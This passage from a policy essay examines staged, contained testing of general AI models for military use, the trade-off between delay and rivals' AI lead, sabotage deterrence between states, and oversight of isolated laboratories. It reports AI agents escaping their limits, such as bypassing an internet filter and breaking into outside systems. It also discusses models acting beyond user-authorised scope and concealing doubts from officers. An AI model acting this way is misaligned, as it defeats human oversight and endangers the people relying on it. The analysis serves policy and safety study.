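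Developers' own thresholds, such as the "Critical" rating that led OpenAI to restrict GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions, currently do more to limit a model's use. These ratings measure how much harm a model could do, not whether it follows its users' intentions. A model could fall below every danger threshold and still fail to report its uncertainty in a fuel plan.

A developer can also rewrite its thresholds. According to Semafor, in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One would expect this from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

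### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved model

OpenAI stopped work several times in the months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. According to its *Path to Astra*, it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days after restarting that run, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

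On 20 September an agent in another training run got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

The pauses show that a leading company can interrupt expensive work in the middle of a race. They are less convincing as stage gates, because OpenAI itself judges whether it is "confident" and it published no test result that would have kept the work stopped. An agent escaped its limits again about three weeks after the largest run restarted. OpenAI may have resumed too early, or perhaps no reasonable check would have caught the new fault.

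The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to a real gate, because OpenAI withheld a wider release on evidence of the model's behaviour. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI shelved the release, Reuters reported on 28 September, citing the Wall Street Journal. This also kept the model off the Pentagon's 30-day timetable, which begins only at public release. But OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision, so the same people could reverse it.

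### Opening a gate early

Almost every gate has an exception for emergencies. Under Directive 3000.09, the deputy defence secretary may waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of one of the officials who would have carried them out. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* covers notification of these waivers. Legislators can object once notified, but the weapon may already be in use.

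The Department of Homeland Security, like the Pentagon, now allows exceptions to its AI rules. Its chief AI officer may waive any requirement of the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must document the reasons and comply with the law and government-wide policy.

An army under attack needs some way to use a system that hasn't finished its tests. Hegseth's September 2026 memo on defences against drones contains one good way to handle what happens after the emergency. It provides for interim approvals, with conditions or a time limit, for systems whose tests point to low or manageable risk. When such an approval runs out, someone has to look at the evidence again.

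The same memo makes refusal harder than approval. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. The article mentions no matching duty to explain an approval. This approach is defensible for a base that expects drones overhead, where delay can kill people and a failed interception is obvious within seconds. For a planning assistant, it would put the burden of proof on the person with doubts while the faults that matter are still hidden.

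The person who decides whether a system may advance may also want the system. Emil Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development. Hegseth also made him responsible for the board that waives the department's rules. A new command meant to spread robotic and autonomous systems would also test them under a Senate committee's defence bill for 2027, which would give the command its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

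The argument for letting users test systems is that they know the conditions and will suffer if a system fails. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt, the effort to create such a command, promise that competitions, exercises and combat performance will decide which systems are expanded and which are ended. For cheap drones, this could produce better evidence than laboratory tests, because units can fly hundreds of them and count the misses. However, Vincent reports that the command must reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, so its leaders will find it hard to report just before then that the drones need another year.

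An outside tester can counter this bias. Directive 3000.09 already gives a role to the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation, who does not run the programmes under test and must approve test plans for the largest ones. Extending that role to general models would be simpler than creating a new office, provided the director had enough staff who understood the models.

### Taking a system back

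A system also needs monitoring after it moves to the next stage. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. But the office that teaches those principles had filled only three of its ten positions, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

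The developer is often the first to learn of a fault, because it sees how the same model behaves with millions of other customers. Under Trump's memorandum, the developer may not disable a fielded system on its own, but the government could agree to a remedy in advance. For example, a contract might state that if the developer reports deception in a particular version, the headquarters will return to the previous version within 48 hours unless a named general refuses in writing. The government would keep control during a battle, and a specific person would be accountable if the warning were ignored.

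### Safety cases

Test results alone can't establish that a general system is ready, so the person seeking approval could be required to present a safety case. This is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Engineers have long prepared such cases for aircraft, nuclear plants and oil platforms.

A safety case for the planning assistant in its advisory role might start from two claims. Tests show that the assistant proposes a dangerous plan less than once in 100 attempts, and exercises with planted faults show that officers catch 95 per cent of dangerous plans. Together these suggest that fewer than 1 plan in 2,000 is both dangerous and undetected. A reviewer can then question whether officers would catch the assistant's own faults as often as the planted ones. The planted faults may be easier to spot, especially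 if the assistant has learned to write persuasively. If officers catch only half of its real faults, the figure rises to 1 in 200.

For the early stages, a safety case can also rest on the argument that the assistant lacks the access to do serious harm, even if it tried. That argument weakens at stage 4, when the assistant can send orders, so the case then has to rely more on how the assistant behaves.

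People who want approval can still write a bad safety case. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades. A ministry could reduce this danger by paying a separate team to try to prove the case wrong and listing in advance the events that would cancel the approval, such as a new model version or a single plan in which the assistant concealed a doubt.

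How far a system can advance on evidence depends on how often its task is repeated and how obvious its failures are. Drone guidance could pass every stage on test results. Supply orders could probably pass after a year or two of live use, since a brigade sends thousands of them and notices when the fuel doesn't arrive. A corps will never fight enough campaigns to test a campaign planner this way, so the planner may have to remain an adviser indefinitely unless a minister is willing to accept the remaining risk openly.

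## What waiting costs in military competition

The seventh premise is that a state can accept the risk of giving rivals more time while it tests longer. Waiting makes a serious failure less likely, but it also makes a rival more likely to gain a decisive advantage, one large enough to defeat or coerce the state that waited. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on how much waiting changes each probability and how bad each outcome would be.

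### The trade-off as an inequality

Let ΔF be the amount by which waiting lowers the probability of a serious failure, and L(F) the loss if that failure happens. Let ΔR be the amount by which waiting raises the probability of a rival's decisive advantage, and L(R) the loss from that. Waiting is better when:

ΔF × L(F) > ΔR × L(R)

Suppose a ministry believes that six more months of testing would cut the risk of a serious failure from 10 to 4 per cent but raise the risk of a rival gaining a decisive advantage from 5 to 8 per cent. The first risk falls by six percentage points and the second rises by three, so waiting is better if a failure would be more than half as bad as the rival gaining that advantage. If the ministry fields narrow capabilities in the meantime and this limits the rise to one point, waiting is better if a failure would be more than a sixth as bad.

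Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system, but the inequality shows which estimates matter most. If poor tests cut the failure risk only from 10 to 8 per cent, the original wait would be worthwhile only if failure were at least one and a half times as bad as losing. A ministry in that position should improve its tests before it asks for more time.

The length of the wait also matters, because testers usually find common faults first. Suppose the first three months of testing remove five of the six points of failure risk, while the risk of losing to a rival rises by half a point every month. Those three months are worthwhile if failure is more than 0.3 times as bad as losing. The next three months remove only one point of failure risk for the same rise in rival risk, so they are worthwhile only if failure is more than 1.5 times as bad. A ministry that thinks the two outcomes are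 equally bad should stop testing after three months.

The inequality leaves out the everyday benefits of having the system sooner, which matter most in wartime. It also treats the two risks as separate, although a failure of the system could give the rival its advantage. If an enemy has planted a backdoor in the model that plans an army's supplies, the army may lose because it fielded the model early.

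In his January 2026 memo for the Department of War, Hegseth told officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". In the example above, he would be right only if a serious failure were less than half as bad as losing. He didn't estimate the probability or the loss for either risk, and the speed measures he ordered can't provide those estimates. In the same memo, he wrote that the American military already leads its adversaries in integrating AI. If that is correct, a few months of testing would risk less than he implies.

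### How far ahead the United States is

ΔR depends partly on the lead, and estimates of the American lead over China differ widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in May that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every question together, based on which questions each model answers correctly. On its scale, 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task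 are roughly 12 times as high.

The choice of tests explains much of the difference between the two-month and eight-month figures. On a well-known set of science questions, GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90. On an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, they scored 78 and 44 per cent. The eight-month figure is more convincing because CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and a developer can't easily prepare a model for unpublished questions.

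Public judgements of America's AI lead over China varied widely during 2026. Business Today (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead. Axios, in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), wrote in July that Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had all but erased the American lead. It had beaten leading American models in a test of front-end coding, the part of programming that produces what users see. British and American government evaluators then found it far behind leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI, the American evaluator, cautions that its estimate comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

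Two estimates from the autumn also conflict. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that the best Chinese models were 3 per cent behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). A later article, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American companies had made it harder to train other models on their models' outputs.

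A 3 per cent gap in benchmark scores can represent many months of progress. DeepSeek's best score on LiveBench was 81.1 and Anthropic's was 83.4. If the leading models had gained only two or three points in the previous half-year because few questions were left to get right, that difference would represent about six months of progress. For general ability, a gap of six to nine months seems a reasonable working estimate for late 2026, with several months of uncertainty either way. Part of that uncertainty comes from models that nobody outside the developers has seen. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China operates unpublished models, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

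Adversaries other than China could also field advanced AI, because anyone with enough computers can download and run an open-weight model. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Suppose the Pentagon tests a new American model for six months before fielding it, while rivals field equally capable models on the day they appear. On these averages, the US would field its model only one month before China, and two months after a state that uses open-weight models.

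### From a better model to a better force

Armed forces almost certainly couldn't turn a lead of a few months in AI into a military advantage. The Cipher Brief calls such a lead "effectively meaningless" in military terms because they take years to put AI to effective use. Aaron Estes, the former defence official who wants systems built for war, told the publication that once models are good enough, the advantage goes to the side that deploys them faster, has better operational data and connects them to its command systems. He thinks a three-month gap between models can disappear quickly if the side that is behind does these things better.

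Estes gives a strong reason to hurry, but militaries should put much of that effort into work that doesn't require the newest model. Annett and Giordano report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, has said the department historically under-deployed AI. The obstacles Estes lists include messy data, unclear authority and old systems not designed to work with AI. A ministry can work on all of these while a new model is still in a sealed laboratory.

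Suppose a corps needs nine months to clean its supply data, connect its software and train its officers on an older, approved model. If a newer model needs six months of contained testing and both efforts start on the same day, the testing delays nothing. If the preparation takes only four months, the testing delays deployment by two months. The delay in the inequality is therefore only the time by which testing outlasts preparation, which may be much shorter than the full testing period.

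This argument weakens as an army gets better at adopting AI. Once the data, accounts and connections exist, a new model can replace an old one in weeks, and testing becomes the main source of delay. But by then the army already has a working model, so waiting delays only the next model's improvements over it.

General models may also be less useful near the front than at headquarters. Most military AI systems need an internet connection, according to The Cipher Brief, and an enemy would try to cut that connection early in a war. The US Army began a project in March 2026 to develop AI for units with poor communications, but it is still at an early stage. Until it succeeds, a rival that is first to field a better general model gains mainly in planning, intelligence and cyber operations.

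### Whether an AI advantage would be decisive

The loss L(R) is enormous if a rival's better AI would let it dominate everyone else, and much smaller if the AI would only somewhat improve the rival's logistics. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance" camp expects the first actor with superintelligence to be able to neutralise its opponents' defences easily. The "extinction" camp expects equally powerful AI but thinks people will lose control of it, whoever builds it. The "replacement" camp expects AI to take over much human work without overturning the military balance.

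Much of the disagreement about waiting follows from these beliefs. The dominance camp thinks the rival's advantage would be a larger loss than the failure, and the extinction camp thinks the reverse. The replacement camp thinks neither loss would change the world, and that fielding a model is like buying any other powerful but unproven equipment.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for dominance in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years over Iraq. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one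 to three years might be just as decisive. He expects superintelligence to defeat even nuclear deterrents by finding submarines, sabotaging weapons with tiny drones and producing interceptors in huge numbers.

The Gulf War is better evidence for the advantage of better equipment than for the advantage of a research lead. When the war began, the coalition had already spent years manufacturing its weapons and training crews to use them. A two-year research lead would produce a similar result only if AI also sped up manufacturing and training. Aschenbrenner predicts that it will, but there is much less support for this than for progress in software.

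In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would be decisive against a nuclear power. He extends his case against a disarming first strike to missile defence, because a country facing a perfect missile shield could still smuggle bombs across the border or hide them in underwater vehicles near ports. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion. By the same reasoning, neither China nor the United States could safely invade the other, even with better AI.

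Fearon's argument holds better for nuclear states than for their partners. He accepts that early users of a technology can seize territory that no nuclear power will defend at all costs, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. China might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A delay of several months could matter in that case if it left the defenders without countermeasures. But he guesses that AI will favour defenders on balance, because attackers have to cross open ground where improved sensors can find them.

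An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors, would make every month of lead more valuable. Chan and colleagues warn that it could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Their calculation depends on r, which measures how fast the automated research workforce grows relative to how fast new discoveries become harder. When r is above 1, progress accelerates. Estimates from three fields of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, and six months would then bring as much progress as five years do at today's pace.

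Other constraints may well slow progress. A large training run can take three months or more, and new weapons still need physical experiments and supply chains. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence as preliminary, and the r estimates assume that AI can do all of the research. Contained development would also preserve some of that progress, because a laboratory can keep improving its models while the armed forces wait for them. A state that also pauses research gives up much more.

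Fearon's view seems more accurate for the models of 2026. A six-month delay in fielding one is unlikely to let any rival defeat a nuclear power. The more realistic risk is a worse result in a limited war or a cyber campaign, which is serious but easier to compare with the harm from a failed system.

### Racing first and spending the lead later

Aschenbrenner agrees that safety needs time, and he thinks a country can get that time by being far ahead. He argues that two countries in a close race would each rush out of fear of the other, and that a treaty would be unstable because whoever broke it could gain a permanent advantage within months. A leader with a comfortable margin could "cash in" part of it, for example by delaying for six months during an intelligence explosion to be surer of safety. Once rivals saw they could not win, the leader would offer them a deal. He also wants AI companies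 to protect the lead with much stronger security.

Longer leads do lower ΔR, so the basic logic is sound. But Aschenbrenner contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month lead and admits that two months would leave no margin for safety. The measured American lead is about seven months. It would have to more than triple to reach two years, and a six-month pause in development would use up almost all of it.

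Trust in containment can also make racing look rational. If a team expects an isolated laboratory to contain a dangerous system, it can build the system first and then study the danger there. It can try different methods of control and keep the system away from real work until one succeeds. The main remaining danger is then a leak. The team's government could also learn from the results which limits to demand from other countries and how strictly to enforce them. Such a team races to build a system but refuses to field it, which is close to staged, contained development.

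The laboratory is the weak point, as OpenAI's failure in July 2026 showed, and a team in a race has the strongest reasons to make exceptions to the laboratory's isolation. The argument works better for a state that builds the laboratory before developing the system, although that state gives up some of its lead before it has anything to test.

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), MIT physicist Max Tegmark rejects the "entente" strategy set out by Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Under this plan, a coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly, block rivals' access to chips and use the resulting military superiority to persuade them to stop competing. Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes. In his view, people are closer to building AI that matches humans at nearly every mental task than to controlling it. He argues that an American sprint would almost guarantee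 a Chinese one, and that both countries would neglect safety.

If Tegmark is right, a failure is at least as bad as losing to China, so waiting is worthwhile whenever it lowers the risk of failure by more than it raises China's chances of winning. This assumes that a state reduces the risk of failure by waiting, but if China built an uncontrollable system while the United States waited, Americans would suffer anyway. Tegmark's argument therefore depends on both countries holding back. He expects each to adopt national safety standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and to use controllable "tool AI" in the meantime.

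Tegmark's standards would also be very hard to meet through testing alone. He wants quantitative guarantees for the most general systems and mentions jet engines, whose failure rate is below 0.0001 per cent an hour. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that an AI system fails on fewer than one task in a million would take three million trials without a failure, or more than eight years at 1,000 a day. Unless developers find a way to prove safety without trials, Tegmark is asking for a wait much longer than any lead could cover.

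The objection is stronger against the promise to use the lead later. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer. Amodei, in a September 2026 essay that Qian quotes, wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. Without a number, a government can always call its present lead too small. Qian adds that fear of China comes from much more than test scores, so a wider measured gap might not make anyone feel safe enough.

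American policy so far supports the sceptics. The Pentagon has kept its 30-day target despite a lead of about seven months. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mostly lasted weeks and came after its agents had escaped, so they are poor evidence that a government would give up half a year of its lead as a precaution.

A government could make the promise more credible by setting in advance how much testing a given lead requires. For example, a law might require three months of contained testing before fielding when the official estimate of the lead is above six months, and one month when it is lower. Officials who wanted to move faster would then dispute the estimate, which would be easy to do, since DeepSeek's own results implied a lead of two months while CAISI found eight. But they would have to do it openly, and the testing would go ahead unless they succeeded.

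### Ahead, level, behind or at war

Six months of testing can do little harm to one state and be disastrous for another. The figures below are invented and are based on the earlier assumption that testing lowers the risk of failure by six points.

| Position of the state that waits | Rise in the rival risk | Waiting pays if failure is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Well ahead | 1 point | a sixth as bad as losing |
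| Level | 3 points | half as bad |
| Behind, with no way to catch up by fielding sooner | 2 points | a third as bad |
| Behind, but faster than its rival at adopting AI | 6 points | equally bad |
| At war with a rival of similar strength | 9 points | one and a half times as bad |

A state that is well ahead has the best case for waiting, but how long that case holds depends on what it does with the time. If it continues developing models in isolation, it can keep its lead in research while giving up some of its lead in fielded systems. Evenly matched states have a harder choice, because each would be safer if both waited, but in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues even a small difference in capability gives the other side a reason to cut corners.

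A country that is behind doesn't always benefit from rushing. If its models are a year old, it may gain little by fielding them six weeks sooner, and it can learn from the leader's mistakes. Rushing makes more sense for a country with slightly worse models that adopts them much faster, because speed is its main advantage. Estes fears that China is, or could become, that kind of rival.

In war, the everyday benefits that the inequality omits can determine whether an army should wait. Suppose a planning assistant might fail in a way that kills 4,000 soldiers, and six months of testing would lower the chance of this by six percentage points, saving 240 lives on average. The army should field the assistant now if it would save 500 lives in those six months by speeding up supplies and warnings, but should wait if it would save only 50.

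Not every war has this effect on the rival risk. The American war on Iran created strong demand for faster target analysis, but Iran was never likely to gain a decisive advantage in AI over the United States during those months. A government that cites a war as its reason for moving quickly should say whether it expects to save lives or fears being overtaken, because a narrow tool may be enough to save lives.

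For the United States in late 2026, delaying a new general model by a few months looks acceptable outside a major war, provided that narrow capabilities still reach users and preparation continues. A delay of a year or more would exceed most estimates of the country's lead and would need a much stronger justification.

A government can further reduce what it loses by waiting by preparing to deploy quickly. If the accounts, data connections and trained users are already in place, it can field a partly tested model within weeks of an attack or a rival's breakthrough. The Pentagon's effort to install new models in 30 days would help with this even if the Pentagon normally waited much longer. But officials would need reliable evidence that a rival had made a breakthrough. Kimi K3's coding results in July 2026 might have persuaded them to field a model early, and the hacking tests would then have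 suggested that they had acted too soon.

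## How rivals, allies and citizens respond to an isolated project

The eighth premise is that rivals, allies and citizens who learn of an isolated project will not respond in ways that do more harm than the isolation prevents. American officials could test Kimi K3 when it appeared, but Chinese officials watching an isolated American laboratory would have nothing to test, because nobody outside the laboratory could use what it builds.

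### Why holding back can look like preparation

Suppose the United States builds a huge data centre at a remote site, cuts it off from the internet, vets everyone who works there and releases none of its models. Beijing can see the building, the power lines and the heat from the cooling plant by satellite. A government would build the same site whether it wanted to test its models thoroughly before anyone used them or to develop cyberweapons in secret and use them all at once.

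A public promise to hold back doesn't prove that a government will do so, since one planning a surprise would make the same promise. Even a sincere government may break its promise in a crisis, and a new president may abandon it. An army that has prepared to deploy quickly can wait with less risk, but its readiness also makes waiting look like preparation for a sudden move.

Governments have both overestimated and underestimated hidden programmes. American officials overestimated how close Nazi Germany was to an atomic bomb, and how many missiles the Soviet Union had in the late 1950s. They also expected the Soviet Union to take longer than it did to build its own bomb, and Western intelligence missed a large Soviet biological weapons programme that defectors later described. A rival that already distrusts the United States will probably overestimate what an isolated AI laboratory can do,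 because it has little evidence that its fears are wrong.

### Acceptance, agreement or coercion

A government that expects a rival to deploy very advanced AI within a year or two can accept this, negotiate an agreement beforehand, or use threats and force to slow the rival down.

States have accepted a rival's powerful new weapons before. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it from getting the atomic bomb, or later the hydrogen bomb. But Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Small countries may have to accept a rival's AI, but a great power might refuse to if it expects to fall permanently behind.

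An agreement before deployment would have to cover the system's uses as well as its safety. China benefits if American tests keep a system from escaping, but not if the same tests give the United States a reliable planner for a war over Taiwan. Both sides can easily accept some uses, such as medical research, but research in fundamental physics could produce new weapons as well as new sources of energy. Each side would also have to show that it was complying.

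Coercion can mean sanctions, sabotage or military strikes. The United States and its partners used sanctions against Iran's nuclear programme. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges, which delayed the programme but did not end it.

Governments can seek agreement with a rival while coercing it. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese organisations rent abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Three days after the restrictions, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by China's account, promised closer cooperation on AI (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

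### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect coercion to prevail. Their theory, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. It holds that a state seeking lasting dominance through AI must expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. The rivals would act because the state could use its system to dominate them, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone.

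Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the theory, now leads AI at Meta. In November 2026 he wrote that it is "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A rival that agreed with him would have a motive to sabotage even a carefully run project.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe the possible attacks as a ladder:

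1. **Espionage.** Spies read a developer's internal messages and get into its facilities and its employees' devices.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders steal model weights, spoil a training run or make chips fail more often.
3. **Overt cyberattacks.** The rival disables a data centre or its power station, or deletes code.
4. **Physical attacks.** The rival strikes a data centre or the power station that supplies it.
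5. **Broader hostilities.** The rival attacks many data centres or threatens targets unrelated to AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper, recommends that governments make known in advance how they would escalate against a rival's AI project, from spying and sabotage to strikes on data centres, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. It also recommends building data centres far from cities and reaching formal understandings that neither side will fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement in 1972, when they limited missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other.

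MAIM depends on a rival noticing a dangerous project in time, being able to disable it, and doing nothing beyond that. Detection is the weakest of these assumptions. A missile launch is obvious within minutes, but a decisive advance in AI might be a new training method run on computers that have already been operating for a year. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that one undisclosed flaw in a phone or a workplace chat program is enough to spy on most AI companies. That was a reasonable answer for companies in 2025 but is much less convincing for a laboratory with no outside connection.

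It is also unclear what would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about AI systems that develop their successors without human involvement. The rising share of Anthropic's research led by AI suggests that companies are approaching that point gradually, so no single step may seem worth a confrontation between nuclear powers. A rival could wait for an unmistakable threat and act too late, or act early and attack an ordinary commercial project.

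Sabotage may also achieve little, because a developer that keeps a clean copy of its weights can restart a spoiled training run, and the rival would have to attack repeatedly. But Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to postpone superintelligence and give both sides a reason to accept inspections, and they do not expect it to last for decades.

Secret attacks could also cause the misunderstandings that the escalation ladder is meant to prevent. Training runs often fail unpredictably, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for sabotage, but a developer could also blame a rival for an ordinary fault. Rendall and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which a state enters a confrontation without knowing that its rival has already compromised its systems. A published ladder would help only if both sides could tell when an attack had happened.

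Hendrycks and colleagues explain convincingly why a rival might want to stop a project, but it is much less certain that mutual threats of sabotage would produce a stable peace.

### Whether isolation invites sabotage

Isolation makes a project harder to attack but can also make it more frightening. Let q be the probability, as the rival sees it, that the project will lead to the rival's defeat, and L the loss it would then suffer. Let s be the chance that an attack prevents this, and C the expected cost of attacking, mainly from retaliation. An attack is worthwhile for the rival when:

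q × s × L > C, or equivalently q > C / (s × L)

The table uses invented figures and assumes that a covert cyberattack costs the rival 9 per cent of L.

| Project | Rival's estimate of q | Chance that the attack works (s) | Attack is worthwhile if q is above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company laboratory | 10% | 60% | 15% | No attack |
| Isolated and secret | 40% | 30% | 30% | Attack |
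| Isolated but open to inspection | 15% | 30% | 30% | No attack |

In this example, isolation halves an attack's chance of success, so the rival must be twice as worried before it attacks. But secrecy makes the rival four times as worried. Inspections remove most of that fear without reconnecting any machines.

Very strong isolation could make covert attacks pointless. If only one in ten would succeed, the rival would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of defeat before it attacked this way. It might then consider missiles. If a missile strike had a 90 per cent chance of working and cost 60 per cent of L, it would be worthwhile once the rival was more than 67 per cent sure of defeat. Isolation could therefore make attacks rarer but more violent. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary because cyberattacks would be enough, but that is true only if hackers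 can still reach the machines.

A government can isolate a project without hiding everything about it. It must protect the model weights, the most dangerous results and the details of its defences, but it can publish the laboratory's location and size, the rules for moving a system to the next stage, and a record of containment failures. Hiding these as well would alarm rivals more and do little to contain the models.

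### What allies would want

Allies may fear exclusion more than attack. A British headquarters that plans operations with an American one would have trouble keeping up if the Americans alone had a better planning assistant. Allies also have recent reason to doubt their access. In June 2026, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' use of Anthropic's newest models for about three weeks. An ally that expects this to happen again may build its own laboratory, which would add a competitor and another place from which model weights could leak.

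Britain is trying to gain influence through common rules. Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to agree a "pact" on AI safety standards at a G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of Politico's reporting. He would need both the United States and China to agree, and few people know what the pact would contain.

The United States could offer allies a limited role early on by letting their government evaluators test contained models. British evaluators already examine frontier models, and they might notice faults that American staff had missed. Giving allies this access would make leaks somewhat more likely, but it would also give them a reason to trust the project and perhaps not to build their own.

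### Who would check a secret project at home

Isolation keeps out journalists, independent researchers and most legislators as well as spies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victims were outside OpenAI and could have reported the break-in if the company had not. A failure inside a sealed government laboratory might have no outside victims until it became much worse. The staff might be the only people who knew, and they could go to prison for disclosing classified information.

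Some citizens would oppose the project however well it was run. Voters from both parties opposed the unchecked growth of data centres in the November 2026 midterms, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A remote site has few neighbours, but people could still object to the work itself. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, so she would presumably object to a laboratory that builds it, even if it were never deployed.

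The more serious worry is that an isolated project could concentrate power. A leader who wants to rule without consent has always needed soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and any of them could refuse or warn the public. Capable AI agents could do some of this work without refusing. The few people instructing the agents in an isolated project would also be the only ones with a system that capable, so nobody outside could use a comparable one to detect or resist abuse. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI-run surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable.

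Fast deployment carries a similar danger because it gives general systems to the armed forces and intelligence agencies, which already have the means to coerce people. A laboratory that supplies only narrow tools keeps the general system from these institutions. The danger from the laboratory itself depends on how far its systems are ahead of everyone else's. At the current pace, a six-month head start would give insiders a better version of what others will soon get, but in an intelligence explosion it would give them far more power.

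Legislative oversight is one safeguard. American law requires the president to keep the intelligence committees of Congress informed, but it lets the president tell only eight congressional leaders about the most sensitive covert operations. Eight politicians without technical staff could not judge whether a model had passed an alignment test. A law on isolated AI projects could require reports to the full committees and fund experts with security clearances to advise them.

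Auditors with security clearances could go further by reading the test logs instead of relying on the project's summaries. They should report to Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does. They could publish how often containment has failed, which stage each system has reached and who approved its move to that stage, without revealing how any model works. Twenty auditors would add little to the risk of leaks from a project that already employs thousands of people.

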